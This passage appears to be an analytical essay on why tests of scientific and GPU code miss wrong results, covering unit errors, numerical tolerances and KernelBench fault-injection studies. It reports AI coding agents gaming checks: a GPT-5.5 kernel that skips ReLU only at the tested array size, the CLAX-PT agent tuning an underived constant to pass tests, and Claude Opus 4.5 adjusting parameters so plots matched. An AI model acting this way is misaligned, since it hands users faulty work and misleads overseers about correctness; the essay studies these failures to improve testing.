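The main text lists the spurious h³ as one of two problems that needed a physicist's hint, but the appendix lists it as one the agent fixed alone and attributes the other hint to the coefficients of some correction terms. Nguyen does not explain the difference. The appendix dates all three discoveries to 4 April, so one remark about magnitudes may have prompted several fixes. This makes CLAX-PT rather weak evidence about how curve-shape checks fail in practice, though the mathematical argument does not depend on it.

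### Why dimensional analysis misses pure numbers

Scientists usually look for mistakes in a formula by dimensional analysis, which means checking that both sides have the same powers of length, time and mass. It is quick and catches the error in 2πL/√g without running any code. But it cannot detect a wrong pure number, because multiplying a formula by a pure number changes none of those powers. Three such numbers cause a lot of trouble in scientific code.

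The Hubble parameter h is dimensionless because it is a ratio of two expansion rates. Mpc and Mpc/h are therefore both lengths, and a dimensional check accepts either unless the code declares them as separate units.

Dimensional checks also miss factors of 2π. A frequency in cycles per second and one in radians per second both have the dimension 1/time, but their values differ by a factor of 2π, or about 6.28. Textbooks also differ on where to put the 2π in a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. In three dimensions, the results can differ by a factor of (2π)³, or about 248.

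The last is the transform length N, the number of samples in a discrete Fourier transform. Transforming the data and then transforming it back multiplies everything by N unless the software divides by N somewhere. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, divides by N in the inverse transform by default. Other software divides by √N in each direction or leaves the division to the user. CLASS-PT uses 65,536 samples when it separates the wiggles from the smooth spectrum. At that length, switching between conventions can change the transformed values by a factor of 256 or 65,536.

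The obvious test, which is to transform some data, transform it back and check that nothing has changed, will pass even if the forward transform is too large by a factor c, as long as the inverse is too small by the same factor. These errors also cancel in CLASS-PT's separation of the wiggles, because the program transforms back, but they give wrong results in software that reports the transformed values themselves, such as a program that measures a power spectrum.

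A wrong quantity also passes dimensional analysis if it has the right dimension. The ignition problem involves gas in a closed volume, so the temperature equation should use internal energy and the heat capacity at constant volume. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 used enthalpy and the heat capacity at constant pressure. Enthalpy and internal energy per kilogram have the same unit, as do the two heat capacities, which differ by a factor of about 1.4 for air at room temperature. Sharma and Raman list a test that species enthalpies are in joules per kilogram, which this program would pass. The program crashed because its temperature went negative, and the reviewers identified the use of enthalpy as a separate fault when they read the code.

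### Test values equal to 1

Dimensional analysis does catch wrong powers of an input, but a test that runs the program can miss them if the input equals 1, since every power of 1 is 1. The one-metre pendulum is a case of this. More generally, suppose a program's result is wrong by the factor

x₁^n₁ × x₂^n₂ × … × x_m^n_m,

where the x's are positive inputs and the n's are the errors in their exponents. A test misses the mistake when the factor equals 1, which means that n₁ ln x₁ + n₂ ln x₂ + … + n_m ln x_m = 0. An input of 1 has a logarithm of zero and drops out of the sum, so its exponent could be anything. When the other inputs have unrelated values such as 1.7 and 0.6, only contrived combinations of exponents satisfy the equation.

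Values of 1 are common in scientific tests, partly because scientists define quantities so that the standard case equals 1. Cosmologists describe the expansion of the universe by 1 + z, where z is the redshift, so a test at the present day (z = 0) cannot detect a wrong power of 1 + z. Nguyen's published accuracy figures are for z = 0.38, where a mistaken (1 + z)³ would change the result by a factor of 2.6. Setting h = 1 would have hidden both errors in the previous section, and setting b₁ = 1 would have hidden the extra factors of b₁ in the hexadecapole. Engineers often test on a unit cube, whose edge, face area and volume are all 1.

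To simplify the algebra, physicists also set constants such as the speed of light to 1. A missing c² then makes no difference until someone converts the output to joules and gets a result that is wrong by a factor of 9 × 10¹⁶.

Other convenient test values can also hide errors. With an input of 2, doubling and squaring give the same answer. A coefficient of 0 removes a term, as with b₄. If two inputs are equal, the test cannot show that the program has swapped them.

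### Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft as it arrived at Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a unit error. The orbiter steered itself with flywheels, which gradually built up momentum, and it routinely fired small thrusters to remove the excess. Each firing also nudged it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

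The specification for this file required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight on the orbiter's asymmetrical solar array kept adding momentum. The small errors accumulated over nine months. The navigators had planned a first pass 226 kilometres above Mars, and the orbiter could survive a pass as low as 80 kilometres. When they later repeated the calculation with corrected values, they got an altitude of 57 kilometres.

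Newton-seconds and pound-seconds have the same dimension, so dimensional analysis would not have caught the error. For the first four months of the flight, format errors kept the navigators from using the files at all. The team made the files usable in April by fixing the format, but that didn't reveal the unit error, and the values were still too small.

The navigators did have a physical measurement to compare with, because the Doppler shift of the orbiter's radio signal showed how fast it was moving along the line of sight from Earth. But most of the thrust was perpendicular to that line and didn't change the Doppler shift, so even a very precise measurement would have missed most of the error. It did show the small part along the line of sight. Within about a week of starting to use the files, the navigators could see that something was wrong with them, but they discussed it by email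 and never resolved it.

The orbiter's own software provided a better oracle. It calculated the same velocity changes in metric units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA's board thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the problem.

The board also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a later case study, adds that neither the programmers nor the testers had properly used the specification that fixed the units. Any tests they wrote could therefore have repeated the program's mistake. (The case study also claims that working in pounds increased the figures. It is the other way round, because a given impulse is a smaller number in pound-seconds.)

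### Unit errors in model-written scientific code

Recent studies have measured how often model-written scientific code is wrong, but their headline figures combine many kinds of mistake. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) tested eight models, the newest from April 2026, on writing input scripts for LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms. For the hardest of three tasks, simulating a projectile striking a niobium target, each model wrote ten scripts, and only one of the 80 was fully correct.

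LAMMPS lets the user choose among several systems of units. In the one called "metal", velocity is in ångströms per picosecond, each equal to 100 metres per second, so a projectile meant to fly at 2,000 metres per second needs the number 20. If a model wrote 2000 instead, the script would fire the projectile at 200 kilometres per second. A syntax check would not catch this error, because 2000 is a valid number in the right place. Holbrook and colleagues checked the syntax and the first ten steps of each simulation automatically, but they had an expert compare the physical settings with a list of target values.

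The models wrote these scripts without running them, so the result applies to first drafts and not to the output of a coding agent. In a follow-up, two models could use the automatic checks while they wrote, and five of their six scripts were fully correct. Six scripts are too few to show whether such feedback reliably removes unit errors.

Running the code may not be enough to catch unit errors. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) studied models that revised programs for quantum problems after seeing the results of running them. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds, mainly from fixing syntax and how parts of the program fitted together. For the more capable models, the main difficulty was getting the science right. The study was not specifically about units, but a similar pattern would be expected for them, since a velocity of 2000 in the wrong unit may not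 produce an error message.

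## Wrong results that fall within the numerical tolerance

A test that compares values in their proper units can catch the errors in magnitude that curve-shape checks miss, but only if its tolerance is small compared with the values. Tests need some tolerance because computers round almost every number they store, so two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit. But when the tolerance is larger than the expected value, the test accepts zero, values with the wrong sign and many multiples of the right answer.

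### How the standard formula treats large and small values

Numerical libraries for Python usually accept an output a when

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|,

where b is the expected value. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount, and the relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the expected value. Suppose the program gets the size of the result wrong by a factor c, so that a = cb. Dividing both sides by |b| gives the scale errors that the test accepts:

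|c − 1| ≤ rtol + atol/|b|.

When the expected value b is large, the term atol/|b| is negligible, and the test accepts scale errors only up to rtol. As b approaches zero, this term grows without limit. Once |b| is no larger than atol, a program that returns zero passes.

NumPy's allclose function has a default relative tolerance (rtol) of 10⁻⁵ and a default absolute tolerance (atol) of 10⁻⁸. The gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units, so a test of it with these defaults allows a difference of just over 10⁻⁸. The test passes if the code returns zero or any positive value up to about 150 times the correct one.

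The approx function in pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, takes the larger of the two allowances instead of adding them, and its defaults are smaller: 10⁻⁶ for the relative tolerance and 10⁻¹² for the absolute one. It would reject both wrong values for the gravitational constant, but it fails in the same way for smaller quantities. The charge of an electron is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and both functions accept zero in its place.

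| Expected value | Largest scale error allclose accepts | Largest scale error approx accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.001 | 0.002% | 0.0001% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100% (zero passes) | 0.01% |
| 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ | 15,000% | 1.5% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 10,000,000% | 1,000% |

An absolute tolerance has a unit, although programmers rarely write it down, so how strict a test is depends on the units used in the calculation. In centimetres, grams and seconds, the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻⁸, and allclose accepts errors of up to 15%. In the units astronomers use for galaxies (parsecs, solar masses and kilometres per second), it is 0.0043, and the largest accepted error is 0.0012%.

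Setting atol to zero removes the problem for any nonzero expected value. NumPy's assert_allclose, a separate function with a similar name, does this by default. But with atol at zero, the test rejects harmless rounding errors when the expected value is zero. For example, the sine of π is zero, but a computer returns about 10⁻¹⁶ because it cannot store π exactly.

### A softmax that returns zeros

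Large errors have passed this kind of test in programs for graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU kernel is a small program that does one piece of the arithmetic inside an AI model. KernelBench, a benchmark released in 2025, gives a language model 250 working programs that use the PyTorch library and asks for faster kernels that compute the same thing. The benchmark runs the PyTorch program (the reference implementation) and the new version on a few random inputs, then uses the formula above to compare their outputs, with atol and rtol set to the same number.

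According to *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026), the original tolerance was 10⁻². A later version uses 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers but keeps 10⁻² for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise.

One of the problems is a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each list has 393,216 entries, so the average fraction is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻² is about 4,000 times as large, and Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that a kernel returning only zeros passes every trial.

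Language models have written kernels that pass in much the same way. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports two among its own results. One applied the softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of to the whole list. Its fractions added up to 384, and every value was hundreds of times too large but still below 10⁻². For two days, the researchers thought this kernel was their best result.

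The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, and its fractions added up to 0.0026. That equals 1,024 divided by 393,216, so the kernel may have handled one block correctly and skipped the rest. The researchers investigated it only because it appeared to run 283 times faster than PyTorch, which is physically impossible for an operation limited by memory speed.

Both kernels could be honest errors, since GPU programs normally process data in blocks and forgetting to combine the blocks is an ordinary mistake. Agarwal and colleagues report that both arose without any training that rewarded the models for passing this check. They add that the benchmark's graded structure makes it tempting to use as a training reward.

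A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would reject the first kernel, whose values are near 10⁻³, but not the second. Agarwal and colleagues tested 60 problems and found that an output of all zeros passes four of them at a tolerance of 10⁻² and two at 10⁻⁴. Checking that the fractions add up to 1 catches both kernels. The faulty mass fractions in the ignition program passed a similar check, but only because the program had divided them by their sum.

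### Measuring a test suite with inserted faults

Individual cases show that a check has gaps, but not how large they are. Mutation analysis measures the size of the gaps by inserting known faults into correct code and counting how many the tests detect. Du and colleagues applied it to KernelBench.

1. They had a language model write a correct kernel for each of 188 problems and checked it against the PyTorch version.
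2. They applied 124 rewriting rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus, wherever a rule fitted. This produced 10,303 altered kernels.
3. They discarded 1,594 that did not compile and 456 that duplicated others or did not change the calculation. (The paper's abstract describes all 10,303 as compilable, but its own table does not.)
4. For each of the rest, they looked for an input on which the altered kernel fails and a correct one passes. They found one for 7,384 kernels.
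5. They ran KernelBench's original check, with five random inputs and a tolerance of 10⁻², on those 7,384.

The fourth step keeps the comparison fair, because some alterations are harmless and a test that accepts them should not count as weak. But it also excludes any real fault whose results stay within the tolerance on every input the researchers tried.

The check missed 1,248 of the faults, or 16.9%. The rate varied widely by type.

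| Type of fault | Number | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | Division instead of multiplication |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | Two axes of an array swapped |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | The wrong choice between tied values |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | The last part of the data skipped |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 27.8% | Parts of the program not waiting for each other |
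| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | Results stored as 16-bit numbers |

The rows add up to 7,362, and Du and colleagues do not account for the other 22.

A single rule, which stores the output as a 16-bit number, accounts for 183 of the 271 precision faults and 169 of the 213 that the check missed. Of the other 88 faults, the check missed half. Rounding to 16 bits normally changes a value by less than 0.1%, so a test with a 1% tolerance correctly accepts the result. The fault becomes serious when a value exceeds 65,504, the largest number the 16-bit format can hold, and turns into infinity. Other precision faults more closely resemble errors an agent might make in a physics code, such as a mistyped constant that is off by 0.1%.

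Random inputs expose most arithmetic faults because the output changes a great deal. They can miss some faults, such as changes to tiny terms. For example, many kernels add 0.00001 to a variance to avoid dividing by zero, and subtracting it instead makes no visible difference unless the variance is also tiny.

All these faults are local changes to a correct program. An agent can also build a program around a wrong idea, as the CLAX-PT agent did with the damping of the wiggles, and no single-line rule produces such an error. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their metric depends on the faults they chose and cannot certify that a kernel is correct. They asked a model to write 60 optimised kernels without mentioning the fault types. Three were wrong. Two of those three compiled, and their faults were similar to the inserted ones, but two examples are too few to validate the whole set.

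### Why more random inputs do not help

KernelBench draws most of its inputs at random between 0 and 1. If one random input exposes a fault with probability p, then n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Five inputs miss a fault with p = 0.5 only about 3% of the time, but no number of inputs drawn this way will expose a fault with p = 0.

Some faults have p = 0 because the inputs are never negative. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so deleting it changes nothing when every input is positive. Other faults appear only with large inputs. A numerically stable softmax subtracts the largest entry before taking exponentials, which can otherwise overflow. Inputs below 1 cannot cause this overflow, so tests that use only such inputs don't detect a missing subtraction.

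*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes generated kernels that relied on the numerical tolerance to pass. For the ReLU problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged if the array had exactly the dimensions used in the test, and computed ReLU correctly otherwise. It appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. The condition on the dimensions makes the shortcut look deliberate.

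Another GPT-5.5 kernel seems to contain an unintentional mistake. It computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is mathematically correct, but it loses accuracy when the two terms are nearly equal. The errors were below 10⁻⁴ on the standard inputs but reached 0.24 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 3, and 0.09 when they multiplied them by 0.01.

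### Better inputs and a tighter tolerance

KernelBench-Verified tests each kernel on four versions of the usual inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with the sign reversed. It also tightens the tolerance to 10⁻³. Zhang and colleagues could not tell how much each change contributed. Du and colleagues measured this by running the new protocol on their altered kernels, this time including some from whole neural networks. Detection rose by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.0 from the new inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance.

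Neither change alters the dimensions of the arrays. GPU programs often split an array into equal blocks, and a test array that divides evenly never reveals faults in handling a leftover partial block. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, had already criticised KernelBench for varying only the values in the test arrays. They re-examined a published set of kernels and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

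Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the dimensions fixed, because writing a kernel for one size is a legitimate way to make it fast. This is reasonable for a speed benchmark, but a scientist who plans to refine a simulation's grid needs the code to work at other sizes and has to test it at those sizes too.

Du and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of inputs that would detect the most faults. For each problem, they used a table of which inputs exposed which faults and repeatedly added the input that caught the most faults not yet caught. To check that the selection was not tailored to particular faults, they also chose inputs using half of the faults and scored those inputs on the other half.

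| Inputs per problem | All faults detected | Faults not used in choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Five random | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| One chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Two chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Three chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Five chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The last column is the fairer measure because every fault in the study has at least one input that exposes it, which makes a score near 100% across all faults partly true by definition. Even the 94.8% covers only faults made by the same rules in the same programs.

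The best pair of inputs was often an ordinary random one and one aimed at a specific weakness, such as an array with a single large value at the end. 90 of the faults showed up only on random inputs. An array that is mostly zeros can hide a fault, because a program that reads the wrong entry usually reads another zero.

Some wrong programs pass because the test compares only an average. One KernelBench problem computes the hinge loss, which scores predictions against targets of +1 or −1 and averages the scores. The predictions form a 32,768-by-32,768 table, and there are 32,768 targets. The reference program matches the targets to the columns, but a kernel written by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 matched them to the rows. The kernel passed on all four versions of the inputs.

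Random predictions have no relation to the targets, so over a billion entries the two averages come out almost equal. By a rough calculation, they typically differ by about one part in 100,000, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would not have caught the error. Predictions that tend to agree with their targets, like those of a working classifier, would expose the difference. Zhang and colleagues count this kernel as a hack, but it could easily be a misunderstanding, because each row of the batch has one target and matching targets to rows is arguably the more natural reading.

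Other faults never appear as a difference between two ordinary numbers. Shah and Shrestha examined 2,638 generated kernels that another project's tests had accepted, and found that 39.5% failed at least one check that uses no tolerance. Most of the failing kernels turned infinities or NaNs ("not a number", the usual result of an invalid calculation) into ordinary values. If the check for this is excluded, the failure rate falls to 8.7%. Whether such a kernel is wrong depends on what its users expect, but in a simulation a NaN is often the only sign that the calculation has failed.

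### Tests that reject correct programs

Tightening a test's tolerance eventually makes it reject correct programs, because rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. GPU kernels add long lists of numbers in many different orders, all of them valid.

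Zhang and colleagues estimate that rounding alone causes an error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ in a sum of a million terms, and up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ after several such steps, so they consider a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ too strict. (The first figure may be too high by a factor of two, because they give the rounding unit as 2⁻²⁴ but use 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is twice that.) When they tightened the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's score on the simplest problems fell from 99% to 83% and Kimi K2.6's from 96% to 72%. Some of the rejected kernels were probably valid, but how many can't be determined from the scores.

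A study that Shah and Shrestha summarise measured the trade-off between catching faulty kernels and rejecting correct ones. It set a separate tolerance for each operation, based on the errors that correct kernels made. Detection of planted faults rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, while the number of correct kernels rejected rose from none to 20 out of 1,882. That trade-off seems worthwhile for most purposes.

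Harsh inputs, like a tight tolerance, can make a correct kernel fail. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the sum is small but the rounding error is still proportional to the size of the terms. Du and colleagues found that a correct kernel summing 4,096 terms failed when they multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300. The kernel passed with much larger inputs when they all had the same sign, because the sum grew too, which increased the error allowed by the relative tolerance.

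This limit affected a published recipe for fuzzing, or testing with many random inputs, that draws inputs whose sizes span a factor of a million. In Du and colleagues' trial, it detected 86.2% of the faults but rejected correct kernels 107 times. The recipe's author released no code, so they reconstructed it from its description. Their first attempt to reproduce KernelBench-Verified had also rejected correct kernels, because they had guessed wrong about its inputs, so the 107 rejections may be due as much to their reconstruction as to the recipe itself.

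When a test falsely rejects correct code, an agent that keeps revising until its tests pass can satisfy the test only by copying the rounding of the reference or introducing an error.

A reference program's own results can vary by more than the test's tolerance. Du and colleagues ran the reference programs for two of KernelBench's largest problems with 32-bit and then with 64-bit numbers. The results differed by more than the tolerance at 352 places in one problem and 9,379 in the other, so passing or failing these tests doesn't show whether the code is correct.

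### Curves that cross zero

Relative error, |a − b|/|b|, also causes false rejections when the expected value, b, passes through zero. Suppose a curve peaks at 100 and the program is off by 0.05 everywhere. The relative error is 0.05% at the peak and 500% where the curve has fallen to 0.01, and the formula divides by zero where the curve crosses zero. Programmers sometimes avoid dividing by zero by putting a lower limit on |b|. Agarwal and colleagues used a limit of 10⁻¹², which made three correct kernels appear wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

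The hexadecapole in CLAX-PT, one of the averages that describe how galaxy clustering depends on direction, crosses zero. According to Nguyen, the agent dealt with this by changing the error measure for that curve. The new measure divides the error at each point by the largest absolute value of the reference curve:

|a − b| / max|b|.

Requiring this measure to stay below 1% is the same as setting rtol to zero and atol to 1% of the curve's maximum. Unlike the curve-shape check, which divides each curve by its own maximum, this measure rescales only the error, so a hexadecapole that is 10% too high everywhere gives an error of 10%. The measure also catches the all-zeros softmax, which has an error of 100%, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend a version of it for that reason.

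The measure allows large relative errors where the curve is low. With a limit of 1% of the maximum, the hexadecapole can be wrong by 10% where it is a tenth of its maximum. Where it is a hundredth of its maximum, the program can return zero and still pass. The program can also put the zero crossing in the wrong place, as long as the curve stays low between the correct and computed positions.

Nguyen reports a largest error of 1.43% for the hexadecapole and 0.89% for the quadrupole, but the two are not comparable because the first is divided by the maximum and the second is an ordinary relative error. Dividing by the maximum can only make an error look smaller, so the hexadecapole's largest relative error is at least 1.43% and probably much higher near the crossing. The change of measure was justified, but it also made the test easier to pass, so a person should review any such change an agent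 makes.

A stricter option is to use both terms of the standard formula and set atol based on the size of the curve. The table compares the two approaches.

| Height of the curve, as a share of its maximum | Relative error allowed by 1% of the maximum | Relative error allowed by 0.1% of the maximum plus 1% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1,000% | 101% |

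The 0.1% in this example is arbitrary. For a code that predicts survey data, the measurement uncertainty is a better basis for atol, since an error far below the noise has little effect on a fit. The uncertainty usually varies along the curve, and atol should then vary with it.

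## Constants tuned to pass at one test point

A tight tolerance offers little protection when a program contains a constant chosen to make its output match the expected value. For example, the pendulum program that returns 2.006√L instead of 2π√(L/g) is right for every length tested on Earth, so testing more lengths there can't show whether it accounts for gravity correctly. On the Moon, the true period is 2.46 times the program's answer.

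Tests check how a program's output depends on an input only if they vary that input. If every test uses the same gravity, g₀, the correct formula multiplied by any function h(g) that equals 1 at g₀ will still pass. The 2.006√L program is the case h(g) = √(g/g₀).

A small change to an input may not expose a tuned constant. For small changes in g, the correct period changes by about half the percentage that g does, so a test with a 1% tolerance catches the missing g only if gravity differs from g₀ by about 2% or more. Gravity at sea level ranges from about 9.78 m/s² at the equator to 9.83 m/s² at the poles, so the program would pass the test anywhere at sea level.

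A test on the Moon exposes the constant, but an agent can then add a second one. The formula √L × (5.517 − 0.358g) gives the right period on both the Earth and the Moon. On Mars, where g is 3.71, it gives a period 28% too long. A program with as many adjustable numbers as there are test conditions can usually match them all, so the tests only really check the formula itself if they cover more conditions than the program has adjustable numbers.

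### The constant 0.27 in CLAX-PT

The agent that wrote CLAX-PT tuned a constant of this kind the day after the module's redesign. Seven of the nine spectra now agreed with CLASS-PT, but the matter and galaxy quadrupoles were still off by 1–2% near the scale of the BAO wiggles. The agent traced the difference to the tree-level spectrum, which is the part of the prediction without the one-loop corrections. The program calculated it as

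P_tree(k) = Pₛ(k) + exp(−k²Σ²) (1 + k²Σ²) P_w(k),

where Pₛ and P_w are again the smooth and wiggly parts of the spectrum.

Chudaykin and colleagues explain that the extra k²Σ² in the bracket prevents the program from counting some of the blurring from large-scale flows twice, because the one-loop corrections already include it. When k²Σ² is small, the exponential is roughly 1 − k²Σ², so multiplying it by 1 + k²Σ² cancels the first-order damping, which the one-loop corrections then supply. This works only if the coefficient of k²Σ² in the bracket is exactly 1.

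The agent replaced this coefficient with an adjustable number α. It ran a grid search, trying a series of values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one with the smallest worst-case error. (Nguyen does not print the modified formula, but the natural reading is 1 + αk²Σ², which restores the original at α = 1.) The best value, α = 0.27, brought the error below 1% in all nine spectra. The test suite passed, and the agent committed the change.

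Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the derivation, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that α had no derivation and did not appear in the reference code. Nguyen then pointed out that the tree-level spectrum needed the same direction-dependent damping, Σ²ₜₒₜ(μ), that the redesigned module already applied to the one-loop terms. The three-line correction moved the tree-level calculation inside the existing loop over directions. All nine spectra then passed without a tuned constant, 50 minutes after the agent had committed α.

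The project had a written rule against "fudge factors" from the start. As Nguyen describes it, under the rule a test failing by even 0.2% meant there was a real bug to find, and reviewers would reject a multiplicative correction tuned to make the test pass. The agent did not report α as a violation. It treated α as a free parameter inside an existing physics formula, whereas the rule seemed to be about corrections applied to a result. Nguyen concludes that the agent followed the literal rule and missed the principle. This reading is generous, since α multiplies something and the agent tuned it to make tests pass. But the same calculation contains several legitimate free parameters, so the agent had a precedent for adding one.

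Someone who compared only the error figures might have kept the constant α = 0.27. With it, the worst error across the nine spectra was below 1%, while Nguyen's final accuracy table gives 1.43% for the hexadecapole in the correct version. The two figures may come from different error measures or ranges of wavenumbers.

### How one number satisfied nine spectra

A single constant could make all nine spectra pass at hundreds of wavenumbers because seven already passed and the other two were only about a percentage point outside the limit. All nine also came from the same formula at the same cosmology and redshift.

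A rough calculation shows what α was probably doing. It assumes k²Σ² = 0.5 and a growth rate f of 0.72, which is about right for the redshift of Nguyen's accuracy table, and leaves out the small δΣ² term. The resulting table shows how much of the wiggles survives in the tree-level matter spectrum, first for a map of true positions and then for the quadrupole of a map distorted by galaxy motions.

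| Spectrum | Correct | α = 1 | α = 0.27 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 91% | 91% | 69% | 61% |
| Quadrupole | 43% | 91% | 69% | 61% |

The agent's formula ignored direction, so for any α it gave the same percentage in both rows. At α = 0.27, the wiggles are too weak in the first spectrum and too strong in the second, by similar amounts. If the undamped wiggles make up 3.5% of the spectrum, a plausible height at this scale, the errors are 0.8% and 0.9%, both just inside the 1% limit. On the same assumption, the quadrupole is off by 1.7% at α = 1, and the spectrum for true positions is off by 1.1% at α = 0.

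This fits what Nguyen reports: quadrupole errors of 1–2% before the change, all errors below 1% at α = 0.27, and errors above 1% in the true-position spectra at α = 0. The real calculation covers many wavenumbers and includes galaxies as well as matter, so the close agreement is partly luck. But it suggests that the agent made three correct spectra worse to improve two faulty ones, and that the damage went unnoticed because the errors stayed within the tolerance.

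### What exposed the constant

Nguyen gives two accounts of how the constant was discovered. In the description of the episode, the question about its meaning exposed it. In the discussion, Nguyen credits a trial with α set to 0, which pushed the errors in the true-position spectra above 1% and supposedly showed that the constant was compensating for a structural defect. Both may have happened within the 50 minutes, but the question seems to be much better evidence. The k²Σ² term belongs in the theory, so a correct program would also fail if someone changed the term's coefficient from 1 to 0. The trial therefore shows that the term matters, but not whether 0.27 is the right coefficient.

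The paper is also inconsistent about tests at other cosmologies. Nguyen says that the suite included tests at varied cosmological parameters from the beginning and that they did not catch α. Yet the description of the episode attributes the miss to a suite that checks only the fiducial point, and the abstract lists testing at diverse parameter points among the practices that were critical for catching what the oracle missed. The agent may have run only the fiducial tests before committing, or the constant may have passed the others too.

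Nguyen writes that the constant would give wrong predictions at any other cosmology, but does not report how large the errors would be. The rough calculation above suggests that they could be small. If matter made up 25% or 40% of the universe's energy instead of about 31%, f at the same redshift would be about 0.66 or 0.78. With everything else unchanged, the quadrupole error would be 0.8% or 1.0%, compared with 0.9% at the fiducial point. A test with a 1% limit would be unlikely to catch either error. For the true-position spectra, the error is 0.73 × k²Σ² × exp(−k²Σ²) times the height of the undamped wiggles, which cannot exceed 27% of that height at any cosmology.

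So the error from α = 0.27 was probably much milder than the pendulum program's error on the Moon, which is a factor of 2.46. It could still matter to users, because errors of even 1% in these effects can bias the cosmological parameters that researchers infer, as Nguyen notes. The derivatives are also a concern, because the program is differentiable. The correct damping depends on the growth rate f, but the tuned tree-level damping did not, so the program would have calculated the damping's response to a change in f as exactly zero.

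The claim about other cosmologies rests on a sound theoretical argument, but nobody has measured the error. Anyone could do so by putting the constant back into the public code and comparing the output with the reference spectra that Nguyen released for those cosmologies.

### Fitted parameters and tuned constants

Physicists often fit constants to data, so a constant without a derivation is not necessarily a mistake. Chudaykin and colleagues' formulas for the three galaxy multipoles contain nine adjustable coefficients. Four describe how galaxies trace matter, four correct for small-scale effects that the theory can't calculate, and one allows for random noise. Since the formulas already include these coefficients, an agent could reasonably ask why it shouldn't add another.

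Nguyen answers that each existing coefficient absorbs a specific physical effect within a controlled expansion, and that α absorbs none. That is correct, but a stronger argument against α is that the agent used it to fit a value the theory already fixes. The coefficient of k²Σ² must be 1, because any other value counts part of the blurring twice. The theory does leave the strength of galaxy bias open, because that depends on how galaxies form.

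Astronomers fit the bias coefficients to observations, refit them for each galaxy sample, and include the uncertainty in their results. The agent instead fitted α to the output of CLASS-PT and then fixed it in the code. CLASS-PT calculates the same spectra without any such constant, so a program that needs one to match it is doing a different calculation, and the constant hides the difference.

Some other cases are less clear. Galaxies moving fast inside clusters make the clusters look stretched along the line of sight, and Chudaykin and colleagues add a term for this as a stand-in for higher-order corrections. They include one of its factors "for convenience" and leave a systematic derivation for later work. A strict rule against underived terms would forbid this, but they disclose what they did and fit the term's coefficient to the data.

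They also choose some numbers by hand, such as the boundary between large and small scales in the integral for Σ², which they set at a wavenumber of 0.2 h/Mpc. They justify this by noting that other physically sensible choices give very similar results, and they treat the remaining dependence as a small theoretical error. An arbitrary number does little harm if the result barely depends on it. The constant 0.27 can't be justified this way, because the suite failed at both 0 and 1.

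### Plots adjusted to match

As in CLAX-PT, a model tuned numbers to get agreement in the project described in *Vibe physics* (2026). Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation during the last two weeks of December 2025. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, gave the agent only text instructions, and edited no files. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. Standard approximations fail at one point of its distribution, and the aim was to repair the prediction there.

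After three days he had a 20-page draft in which the theory agreed well with a simulation. Reading it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. When he questioned a term containing ln(3), Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. Claude had also simplified a formula in a way that guaranteed the expected result when one factor equalled 1 but gave wrong results for other values.

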